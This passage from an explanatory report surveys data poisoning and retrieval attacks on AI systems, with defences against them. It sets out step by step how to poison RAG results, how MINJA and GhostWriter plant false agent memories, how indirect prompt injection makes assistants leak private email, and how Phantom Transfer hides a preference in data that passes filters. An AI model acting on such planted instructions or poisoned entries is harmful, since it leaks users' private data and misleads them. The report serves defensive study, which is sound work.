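- If the patient's record is in the data, the three nearest examples are the three exact copies. Two say "ill", so the classifier answers "ill".
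- If it isn't, the three nearest are the attacker's own. Two say "healthy", so the classifier answers "healthy".

An attacker can infer whether a person's record was in the training data from a single query that returns only a label. Membership can be sensitive in itself, since being part of a medical study may reveal a diagnosis.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the same principle to neural networks, although these don't classify by a simple vote. They planted copies of a picture with a wrong label, so that the correctly labelled original, if present in the training data, would contradict the copies and have an unusually large effect on the network. Planting correctly labelled copies would have been useless, because the network would then classify the picture confidently whether or not the original was there.

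On CIFAR-10, adding eight mislabelled copies of a picture to the training data raised the share of training pictures that the attacker could identify as such from 7% to 59%, with one false alarm per 1,000 pictures that were not in the data. For one picture of a ship, the network's confidence in the right label was between 99.98% and 100% before the attack, whether or not the picture was in the training data. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was in the data, and at most 2.4% if it was not.

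The strongest attacks also used surrogates to learn what confidence to expect for each picture, but poison made the surrogates largely unnecessary. With 16 mislabelled copies and no surrogates, the attacker identified 43% of the training pictures at the same rate of false alarms, compared with 0.1% without poison, which is no better than chance.

**Secret numbers in text.** Tramèr and colleagues inserted random six-digit numbers into the training text of small language models. The attacker knew the words before the number and ranked all million possibilities by the probability the model gave them. The right number typically ranked 9,018th without poisoning and 230th with 64 poisoned insertions, in which the same words came before a string of zeros.

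That improvement requires the attacker to also choose the words before the secret, for example by designing the form that people fill in. When the attacker could only plant the zeros, the number of guesses needed fell by a factor of about 3.5. The 230 guesses also exclude the queries needed to obtain a probability for each of the million candidates, and a service that returns only text doesn't provide those probabilities.

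**Making the secret the most likely answer.** Al Mamun and colleagues designed an attack that can work with text alone. The attacker knows the form of a record, such as a sentence giving a named person's Social Security number, but not the number. The attacker tries to make wrong numbers less likely, so that the true one becomes the most likely answer.

Only one of the three threat models fits a black-box outsider. In that one, the attacker supplies training examples and later queries the model. The attackers in the other two control some of the training. One can alter the training procedure to make it push the model away from wrong numbers. The other is one of several organisations that each train a copy of the model and share the resulting changes to its weights.

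The attacker wants to make wrong numbers less likely, but training on a wrong number normally makes it more likely. The attacker therefore puts a short string of tokens before each poisoned sentence. They use a surrogate model with the victim's architecture to choose a string such that training on the whole sequence moves the weights in the direction that makes the wrong number less likely when the string is absent. Geiping and colleagues used this method, called gradient matching, on images. Meanwhile, the victim's training on the real record makes the true number more likely.

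Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 secrets in each model. After data poisoning, the smallest model, with 82 million parameters, gave 54% of the secrets a probability above one half. Three Llama models, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, did so for 98% to 100% of the secrets, while unpoisoned versions of the same models did so for at most 1%. An attacker who sees only text could recover a secret with a probability above one half by querying the model a few times and taking the most common answer.

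The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers trained the models for 20 passes over the data, so each secret appeared repeatedly. In a similar experiment on models that answer questions about images, they added 10,000 poisoned examples to about 200,000 clean ones, making nearly 5% of the training data poisoned. The results suggest a risk for companies that fine-tune models on customer records together with data from outsiders. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, where a model may process each document only once.

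Differential privacy is a training method that caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. Its guarantee is measured by a number called ε, where a small ε means strong privacy and an infinite ε means no guarantee. Al Mamun and colleagues found that this training stopped the poisoned model from writing out the secret, but they claim another attack gets around it. The attacker compares the probability the model assigns to each candidate number with the probabilities of slightly different numbers, and looks for the candidate that stands out most.

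The results don't support so broad a claim. The secret ranked first only where ε was infinite. It was among the top 50 candidates at ε = 500 and the top 100 at ε = 10. The test also used the attacker who can alter the training procedure, not the one who only supplies data. But stronger privacy increased the poisoned model's error on ordinary text, which was 4.81 at ε = 10, compared with 0.71 at the lowest noise setting.

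Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler cap on how much error any one example can contribute to training. A moderate cap greatly weakened the poisoning of chosen pictures, but not an attack in which one party supplied half of the training data to expose everyone else's. It did little against attacks that use no poison. A much tighter cap reduced the success of those attacks nearly to chance, but raised the classifier's error rate from 9% to 13%.

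### Restricting outputs and queries

Operators can also limit what users see or how often they can send queries. The table shows how long some of these attacks would take under a limit of 1,000 queries a day. The experiments had different targets and goals, so the figures show only the scale of each task.

| Task | What the attacker sees | Queries | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with four surrogates | Full scores | 117 | Same day |
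| Testing for a backdoor that works 2% of the time | Label or text | 149 | Same day |
| Evasion without surrogates | Full scores | 2,317 | 3 days |
| Training a surrogate on digits | Label | 6,400 | 7 days |
| Forcing a chosen label (2018) | Full scores | 11,550 | 12 days |
| Forcing a chosen label (2018) | Top score | 49,624 | 50 days |
| Ranking every six-digit secret | Probability of chosen text | 1 million | 2.7 years |
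| Forcing a chosen label (2018) | Label | 2.7 million | 7.4 years |
| Making FalconsAI sort faces | Full scores | 25.6 million | 70 years |

**Hiding scores** makes a direct search take many more queries. In the 2018 experiments, an attacker with only labels needed over 200 times as many as one with full scores. But labels were enough for Papernot and colleagues to build their surrogate, and they are enough for a poisoner to test a backdoor. Hiding a language model's probabilities prevents an attacker from ranking a million candidate numbers directly, but not from reading a secret that poisoned training data has made the most likely answer. Honest customers also lose the use of the scores. For example, a website that checks uploaded pictures can't accept confident answers automatically and send doubtful ones to its staff if it only gets labels.

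**Rounding scores** hides small changes. An attacker can make changes large enough to show up after rounding, or switch to a method that needs only labels. Poisoning can also make a difference too large for rounding to hide. For the ship, scores of 99.98% and 99.99% both round to 100%, but after poisoning the rounded score could be 28% if the picture was in the training data and no more than 2% if it was not. Most customers would hardly notice rounding to whole percentages, but a doctor screening for a rare disease might, because a risk of 0.4% would appear as zero.

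Operators could instead alter each input slightly at random before classifying it, though this would cause some extra mistakes on legitimate inputs. Cerreta and Costa tested their finished patterns against small shifts, blurring, recompression and changes in brightness, and accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. They did not test random alterations during the search for those patterns, when the alterations would have made every measurement less reliable.

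Rate limits work best against searches that need the most queries. They barely slow an attacker who has good surrogate models or wants to test a backdoor, and they don't affect altered images prepared elsewhere and submitted once. A low limit also excludes customers with large legitimate jobs, such as a photo library sorting a million pictures. If the operator sells those customers a larger quota, an attacker can buy one too. No remote limit applies to a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, even if encryption hides its weights.

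**Identity checks** make it harder to evade a limit by opening many accounts. A patient attacker can still work from one verified account, and others may use stolen or borrowed identities. The checks themselves often rely on machine learning. The NIST taxonomy reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used for benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Honest users lose their anonymity, and people without suitable documents may lose access.

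**Detecting related queries** can reveal a search because a search usually submits many versions of one image. Blacklight, a system that Cerreta and Costa describe, stores short codes computed from past inputs and flags groups of nearly identical inputs. Cerreta and Costa expect such a system to recognise their search but did not test it. An attacker could do most of the search on surrogates and send the target very few versions, or spread the queries over several accounts, which helps if the operator compares inputs only within each account. Honest users also submit near-duplicates, such as neighbouring video frames or successive drafts of a document, so a strict detector would block some of them. The operator also has to keep a record derived from everyone's inputs, which some customers may not accept.

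## Changing answers through retrieved documents and stored memory

An attacker can plant false text in the documents or saved notes that a product retrieves before it answers. Query limits don't stop an attacker who does this without sending any queries.

### How a planted text reaches the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of fetched documents. The software commonly uses an encoder that gives texts about similar things similar lists of numbers. It encodes the documents in advance and each question when it arrives. To score a document, it can multiply the document's list by the question's list, number by number, and add up the results. It then puts the k highest-scoring documents into the model's input along with the question.

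Suppose each list had only two numbers, k was 2, and a question about the moons of Mars had the list (0.8, 0.6). Three documents might score as follows:

- The moons of Mars, (0.7, 0.6): 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92
- The soil of Mars, (0.9, 0.1): 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78
- The moons of Jupiter, (0.2, 0.9): 0.16 + 0.54 = 0.70

The model would read the two documents about Mars. A planted text with the list (0.8, 0.6) would score 1.00 and replace the one about soil, so the model would read one true text and one false one.

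Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for such an attack. The software must retrieve the planted text for the chosen question, and a model that reads the text must then give the attacker's answer. Their black-box attacker can't see the documents, the encoder or the language model, and uses a separate part of the text to meet each condition. The first part is a copy of the question, because no other text would resemble the question more closely. The second is a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker has a language model write the passage, checks that a model given only this passage gives the false answer, and tries again if it doesn't. This took between one and three tries on average.

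The two parts worked better together than alone. In a test on 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, the combination produced the wanted answer 97% of the time, and on two other sets of questions it did so 99% and 91% of the time. In the Wikipedia test, the software always retrieved the copies of the question, but these alone produced the wanted answer only 3% of the time. The false passages alone succeeded 69% of the time, because the software retrieved only about half of them.

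These figures from 2024 come from an easy setting for the attacker. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question and the software retrieved five, so the model received almost no other text. The attack succeeded less often when the software retrieved more than five. The experiment shows that an attacker can fill most of the search results for a question known in advance, but it provides little evidence about how a model handles conflicting sources.

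### One false document among true ones

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single text per question. The text claims that sources giving the correct answer are outdated. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tried the attack on four systems built on GPT-5-mini, using 921 questions for which an ordinary search also found a correct source. The table compares CorruptRAG with a plainly worded false passage, in cases where the software retrieved that passage. It covers only questions that each system answered correctly without an attack.

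| System | Plain false passage | Passage that discredits other sources |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads ten passages at once | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Ten models read one passage each, then debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| One model runs its own searches | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| One model sorts and compares about 2,600 passages in parts | 16.1% | 24.4% |

All the systems used the same underlying model, so the differences come from how each one found and read its sources. The debating system is hard to judge because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without an attack. The system with 2,600 passages did best, but Korn could not tell whether it compared sources more carefully or just had far more true passages to outweigh the false one.

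For the simplest system, the wording of the false passage mattered more than getting it retrieved. The system retrieved the plain passage for only about 61.5% of questions, which limited the passage's overall success rate to 30.7%. Guaranteed retrieval would have raised this to roughly 49%. The rest of the rise to 81.9% came from attacking the credibility of other sources.

Commercial systems often add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate document and reorders the candidates. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that adding a reranker cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on a Llama model from 72.6% to about 35%. The success rate of a more rigidly worded version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. The reranker had been trained only on harmless documents. But the researchers also added the question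 to every candidate before reranking, which removed the planted text's main advantage, so the reranker alone doesn't explain these drops.

Yang and colleagues then redesigned the attack so that the false passages read like focused encyclopedia entries. An attacker with access to the reranker's weights can also alter about 1% of the text to improve its rank. They report that the redesigned attack works well even with one planted document. A reranker therefore gives less protection against an attacker who expects it than the low figures for older attacks suggest.

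Search agents, which run several web searches before they answer, face similar attacks. *SafeSearch* (2025) tests how they behave when their search results include an unreliable website. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review, the highest attack success rate in *SafeSearch*'s 300 test cases was 90.5%, and false claims that are hard to verify were the most dangerous. The review also describes newer agents that follow up and cross-check, which often weakens the effect of a single planted page. Attacks succeed more often again if the attacker can place one coordinated result in every search the agent makes.

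Such tests give the agent the false page directly, but a real attacker has to get the agent to find it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured that step on live services. The researchers invented ten harmless topics and published one post about each on three websites. Every day for a week, they asked ten AI search services three questions per topic. For an invented smart-home device, 47 of 210 answers cited the posts and 35 contained the made-up details, all from three of the ten services. DeepSeek cited none of the posts on any topic, so planting a page can work within a week on one service and fail on another.

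### The hot-dog ranking

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a false article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which had few visitors. The article cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Germain told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that he had acted on a tip that a blog post could be enough to change what chatbots tell other people.

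Germain's page took about 20 minutes to write, according to eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026), and Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in its search results repeated the claims within 24 hours. ChatGPT repeated them too, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, which adds that almost nobody had ever searched for the topic. The page therefore had hardly any competition, so the case is weak evidence that one page could change an answer about a well-covered subject.

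### Telling retrieval from training

A one-day delay practically rules out training as the cause, because about a year passed between Olmo 3's last web text and its release. A search index can pick up a new page within hours. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains that chatbots sometimes search the live web instead of answering from what they learned in training.

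Timing is less helpful when a page has been online for years. Anyone can then try three tests, repeating each question several times because answers vary:

1. **Switch search off.** Ask in a new conversation with the assistant's memory off as well. If the false answer disappears, it probably came from a fetched page or a saved note. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or guessed it, so the question should ask for a detail that nobody could guess.
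2. **Remove the page and ask again.** A retrieved answer should change once the software stops using the page, while an answer learned in training should stay.
3. **Change a detail on the page.** If the answer changes to match, the software is reading the page.

The removal test can mislead. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI search services use web pages, found that the services' answers can be out of date, so a false answer that survives for a few days after removal may come from a stored copy. Other websites may also have copied the claim, as news reports about Germain did. The study got firmer evidence by using its own websites, placing codes in the pages, changing the pages between questions, and checking the server's log for visits from each service.

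Similarly, a chatbot that repeated a propaganda article from the Pravda network might have just retrieved it, even if the article was also in its training data.

### False facts and hidden instructions

Germain's page contained a false fact, but other planted documents contain an instruction, such as a request to send private files to the attacker. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it works if the model treats the instruction as a command from its user.

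*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes how security companies demonstrated each kind. Zenity Labs used a single document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, confidently state false facts. Noma Security put instructions in a shared Google document, and Google's Gemini search then leaked months of private emails and documents without the victim clicking on anything.

An attacker can also hide either kind of text from people. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes pages that look harmless in a browser but contain extra text that the agent's software extracts. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text would reveal the hidden text, but it wouldn't reveal a false claim in the visible text.

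Tools that look for commands also miss false facts. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) asked a ChatGPT model to find prompt injection in malicious emails. It flagged 85% of the emails with direct orders but only 6% of those with false facts or polite requests. Another detector, trained for the task, flagged no emails in either group.

### Notes that an agent saves

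An agent with long-term memory saves facts, summaries or records of past tasks and retrieves them much as it retrieves documents. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false entry in this memory. Ordinary messages can cause the agent to write the entry itself, so the attacker may not need access to the memory store.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, introduced an attack of this kind called MINJA. It targets agents that save each question together with the reasoning that answered it, and that look up three to five similar records as examples when a new question arrives. The attacker is an ordinary user who shares this memory with other users. In a hospital, the goal might be for questions about patient A to return the data of patient B:

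1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data are now stored under B.
2. The agent's reasoning begins by repeating this claim and goes on to look up B. The agent saves the record.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and follows the same reasoning.
4. The attacker keeps shortening the note until only an innocent question remains, now saved with the false reasoning.
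5. A doctor asks about patient A. The agent retrieves these records because the questions are similar, and looks up B.

The gradual shortening lets the attack meet both conditions from PoisonedRAG. The saved question resembles what a doctor would ask, so the software retrieves it, and the saved reasoning leads the software to the wrong patient.

Dong and colleagues tried MINJA on agents that ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and handled hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions led to the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for one set of hospital records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

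The hospital agent's memory held only four records at the start, and the other agents' memories were empty. Other users also asked 30 to 50 questions during the attack, but none concerned the victim's subject. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of these questions from 25 to 100, success on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on the other set and in shopping.

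*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested how honest records about the victim affect a memory poisoning attack. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. With six honest records in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. Llama's memory still held nearly all the malicious records. When the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three, the attack succeeded 27% of the time on Llama and 38% on GPT-4o-mini.

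Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way, but they tested only one pair of patients. Their attacker sent two to four messages, while the attacker in the original hospital tests sent 15 questions, each with a series of shortened notes. Their agent also measured similarity letter by letter instead of using an encoder. The total size of the memory may matter less than how many honest records resemble the victim's question, and there would be none for a newly admitted patient.

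MINJA also needs a memory that users share, but many personal assistants keep a separate memory for each person. Another obstacle, described in *MemPoison* (2026), is that some agents save only selected parts of what they read.

GhostWriter, an attack by Torres and colleagues, plants false entries in an assistant's memory by sending the victim an email or calendar invitation, so it doesn't need shared memory. For example, an email might falsely announce that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the false address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The researchers tested five memory systems with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each memory already held a simulated week of emails and meetings. About 98% of the false entries got into memory, and the assistants acted on them about 60% of the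 time on average.

Existing memories gave much less protection here than in the hospital test. One likely reason is that people change addresses, so older notes with a different address don't clearly contradict the new one. A week is a short history, though, and the experiments used simulated email accounts.

### Restricting what a system reads, saves and does

The simplest restriction is a list of trusted sources. A company's help desk could retrieve only from manuals that a few employees can edit, which would shut out Germain's website. An attacker who can edit a listed source could still change the answers. Wikipedia accepts edits from strangers, and Noma Security's instructions arrived in a shared document. A general search service can't use a short list without losing most of the web. Google instead treats attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search as spam. It clarified this on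 15 May 2026 without adding new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

A system can also require independent sources to agree. In Korn's tests, one false passage competed with nine others, and a system that counted sources instead of weighing their claims about each other might have rejected it. Counting works only if the sources are independent, and *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* includes an attack in which several planted results seem to confirm one another. Agreement also can't settle a question that only one page answers, as with the hot-dog contest. The system could then tell the user that it found only one source, or decline to answer. A strict version of this rule would also exclude true information that has only one original source, such as a shop's opening hours.

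The operator can limit who may write to an agent's memory. Torres and colleagues had a language model score each new entry on seven criteria, including who sent it and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. This cut the share of false entries saved to an average of 15% with three of the four models, but the share was still 77% with a small Llama model. A second check when the agent retrieved an entry brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama. The agents remained almost as useful as before. However, the attackers did not know about the checks and did not try to get around them.

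Other attempts to have a model judge entries went badly. Sunil and colleagues' system gave each entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave the highest possible score to all 82 entries it accepted, 54 of which were malicious. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag anything risky, and it flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about one set of hospital records.

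A fixed rule based on where text came from is more predictable than a judgement about the text itself. For example, an assistant could save facts from emails as unconfirmed notes and let only the user change a contact's address. The user would then have to confirm genuine changes, which is little work for addresses but a lot if the rule covers everything the assistant learns.

Some false entries will get through, and the harm they do depends partly on what the agent is allowed to do. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send any, and one that drafts replies can let a person check the address and send them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers a similar control over reading, which checks permission for each piece of retrieved knowledge.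 This check would limit what an instruction in a shared document could make the agent leak.

Such limits become more important as models gain tools. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that protections designed for systems that only produce text don't carry over cleanly to systems that fetch data and take actions. For instance, a filter on a chatbot's answers won't stop an agent from sending a file before it answers. But an agent with fewer permissions can do less on its own, and users who must approve each step may start approving without looking.

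### Undoing the damage

An operator who finds a poisoned document can delete it or block the website, and answers return to normal once the software clears its stored copies. Poison in a model's weights is much harder to remove, as it was in the backdoored agents described earlier.

Memory is easy to change, but finding everything that needs deleting may be difficult. An assistant may have saved a summary of the malicious email or merged the false fact into an older note, and deleting the email would remove neither. In MINJA's hospital tests, the agent saved a record of every question, so a doctor's question that produced the wrong patient's data could become a misleading example. Deleting only the attacker's records would leave the doctor's record in place. Operators can prepare by storing the origin of each entry, including any older entries the agent used to produce it, and by keeping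 dated backups. Restoring a backup from before the attack removes the poison, but also everything legitimate the agent has learned since.

None of this recalls an email the agent has already sent or reverses a treatment based on another patient's records. Deleting a web page may also fail to protect future models if a crawler has already copied it.

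## Filtering, certifying and auditing training data

A developer who has collected a planted page can still remove it before training, train in a way that limits its influence, or look for its effects in the finished model. Usually the developer doesn't know whether the data contain any poison, how much there is, or what the attacker wants it to do.

### Records of where data came from

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and whether it has changed since. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends that organisations protect each dataset with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Under this scheme, whoever later changes an item signs the new version, and the organisation stores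 it as a new entry in an append-only ledger, a list whose earlier entries nobody can alter without detection. Before each training run, the organisation checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails.

These records protect data that a developer already holds. An intruder who added 250 documents to the database would either cause a failed check or leave a signed entry. If a website turns out to be poisoned, the developer can also use the records to find every document that came from it and every model trained on those documents.

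A signature can't show that the data was harmless when someone signed it. If an encyclopedia's snapshot contains a false edit, the publisher's signature covers that edit too. An annotator who deliberately rates harmful answers highly can sign those ratings. The agencies admit a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed details of who made a file, such as a picture, and how they edited it. The credentials help to show whether a file is authentic, but not whether its content is true.

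The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data, but this wouldn't cover poisoned data that nobody has found. Companies that build on another developer's model depend heavily on such promises because they may never see its training data. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, a later guidance sheet lists training data among six parts of the AI supply chain that buyers should ask vendors about.

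Web pages rarely come with a signed original, so the NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. But developers normally delete repeated text, as the Olmo team did, so they would have to count the copies before deleting them. As in retrieval, the rule would also exclude anything that appears in only one place. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist, but few developers of large language models could follow that advice.

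A cap on how much each source can contribute is a milder rule, though the guidance doesn't include one. If an attacker needs 250 documents and the developer accepts at most ten from any domain, the attacker needs 25 domains. The cap would hinder someone who owns one large website, but hardly affect someone who posts comments on hundreds of other people's sites. It would also discard useful text from large sites, and exempting the best of them would make them more attractive targets.

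The guidance also suggests adding clean data until they outnumber the poison, but in experiments this did little against backdoors with rare triggers. It further suggests treating sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and slow ones as natural drift. However, a backdoor may cause neither kind of change, and the attack that Barreno and colleagues analysed is gradual.

### Removing suspicious examples

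A filter examines the data themselves and removes whatever looks poisoned.

**Outlier filters** look for examples that differ from others with the same label. One method, activation clustering, runs each picture through a trained model and records the values in the model's final layer. It then splits each class into two groups and removes the smaller one. This works if the poisoned pictures form their own group, but it works less well against an attack such as gradient matching, which gives poisoned pictures much the same features as clean ones.

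**Loss-based filters** use the loss, which measures how far a model's output is from an example's label. A wrongly labelled picture often has a high loss early in training because it conflicts with the rest of the data. A picture with a trigger may have a low loss because the trigger is easy to learn. Confusion Training mixes the suspect data with clean pictures that have random labels. These labels disrupt what the model learns about real objects, so it fits ordinary pictures badly. It can still learn to connect the trigger with its label, so the examples it fits well are the suspicious ones.

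**Similarity-based filters** compare each example with its neighbours or with examples that someone has already checked. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, needed only 22 checked pictures for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They used two clean pictures from each class and two confirmed poisons. The filter uses an encoder trained on a separate collection to measure how similar each unchecked picture is to each of the 22. Its estimate that a picture is poisoned is

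Σ e^(τs) g / Σ e^(τs)

where s is the similarity to a checked picture, g is 1 if that picture is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. The filter removes the picture if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean pictures. Each poison then counts about 49 times as much as each clean picture, and the estimate is 98 / (98 + 20), or 83%. If the similarity to the poisons were only 0.7, the estimate would be 27% and the picture would stay.

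Han and colleagues tested the filter on three clean-label attacks, each at three strengths, with 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000. The filter found at least 480 of the poisoned pictures on average and removed between 769 and 995 pictures in total, so roughly a third to a half of what it removed was clean. Gradient matching succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 trials without a defence, and in at most one with the filter. In one of these tests, a rival method called EPIC also limited gradient matching to one success, but it removed about 20,000 pictures.

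Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about five percentage points in the gradient-matching tests. Removing pictures probably didn't cause this, because accuracy fell just as much with another filter that removed only about 200. Some other difference in training seems a more likely cause.

The filter worked less well against backdoors. It cut one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 13%, but another's only from 94% to 46%. A competing method cut the success rates of all four backdoors to about 10% or less, but the models trained on the remaining data were right only about half the time.

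The filter's main weakness is that someone must first find two confirmed poisons. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. The two examples must also resemble the rest of the poison. An attacker who knew about the filter could make the poisoned pictures more varied, though this might make each one less effective. Han and colleagues did not test the filter against such an attacker or with a poison among the supposedly clean examples, and they tested only images.

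### Poison with no visible sign

Filters depend on some difference between poisoned and clean examples, but the difference may be too faint to find. In subliminal learning, one language model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait (Cloud, Le et al., *Subliminal Learning*, 2025). A model with a fondness for owls wrote strings of random numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers became fond of owls too. The effect almost disappeared when the models came from different families, perhaps because it depends on both models starting from the same weights.

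That would make it a poor attack for an outsider who doesn't know the victim's model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a version that works across families. They tried to make models favour one of four targets, which were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom:

1. They told one model, the teacher, to love the target and had it give short answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions from a public dataset.
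2. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target.
3. A second model rated each remaining answer three times for any sign of favour towards the target, and they deleted the answer if any rating was above zero.
4. They trained other models, the students, on what was left. A developer using the same data would expect only shorter answers.

In one surviving example, the question is what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary." Yet after training on the set meant to favour the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 named the UK in about half of its answers to questions about its favourites. Models trained on similar short answers without the hidden preference almost never named the target. The attack worked with nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, but its strength varied widely. With Qwen3-14B as the student, for example, the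 success rate was 96% for Reagan and 12% for Catholicism.

Draganov and colleagues then applied 11 defences to the data before training. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target afterwards.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of examples at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Remove examples with unusually frequent words | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
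| The same, compared with a clean version of the data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| A model looks for suspicious themes | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| A model receives a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| A model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures (outlier filter) | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE (outlier filter) | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
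| Isolation forest (outlier filter) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| A classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues tested ten real defences, plus random removal as a control. The classifier stopped one of the four attacks. Paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, which is more than the marginal effect they describe, though the rate for the United Kingdom rose. No defence worked consistently, even those with far more information than a real defender would have.

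Both the word counts and the judging model found every example of a cruder, standard backdoor that inserts an odd word in the text. Against the new attack, the judging model with a full description flagged at most 5.8% of examples. One that it caught was a list of things people forget for parties, which included the British term "bin liners". Paraphrasing changed this to "trash bags", but the model trained on paraphrased answers still favoured the United Kingdom.

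Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between styles of wording and the things they describe, so a student model can pick up a preference from many faint hints. Consistent with this, open-ended instructions transmitted the preference more effectively than instructions with only one reasonable answer. The researchers have not identified which features of the text matter.

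In most of these experiments, the attacker supplied the entire fine-tuning dataset. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one twice as large with the same proportions. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. This test covered only one target and one student model, but if the result holds more widely, a developer who combines instructions from many unrelated contributors has some protection against any one of them.

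The experiments covered only short answers and supervised fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues noticed nothing suspicious in the examples, but did not formally test whether human reviewers would.

### Voting among separately trained classifiers

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated number of poisoned examples, whatever they look like, can't change a particular prediction, so it doesn't need to recognise them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets such a proof by training many classifiers on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

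A hash function assigns each training example to a part of the data using only the example itself. For pictures, the function adds up all the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. A planted picture therefore goes into one part and can't change where any other picture goes. It can affect only the classifier trained on that part, so it can change only one vote.

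Suppose there are 250 parts, and on one input 150 classifiers vote "cat", 80 vote "dog" and 20 vote for other labels. In the worst case, each planted example turns a vote for "cat" into one for "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After 35 planted examples, the result is 115 to 115. If the rule for ties favours "cat", 35 examples can't change the answer. If it favours "dog", the guarantee covers only 34. In general, the guaranteed number is

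(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down,

with one more vote added to the runner-up if it would win a tie.

Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, and these may fall in different parts. A guarantee against 35 changes therefore covers only 17 altered pictures. The guarantee means only that the planted examples did not decide the answer, so "cat" may still be wrong. It holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the system, including the hash function.

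A lead of 70 votes is unusual on a difficult task. With 250 parts, each classifier trains on about 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures and is right only 35% of the time. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. Its last column gives the largest number of examples that could be added or removed with at least half of the test pictures still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed number |
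|---|---|---|---|---|
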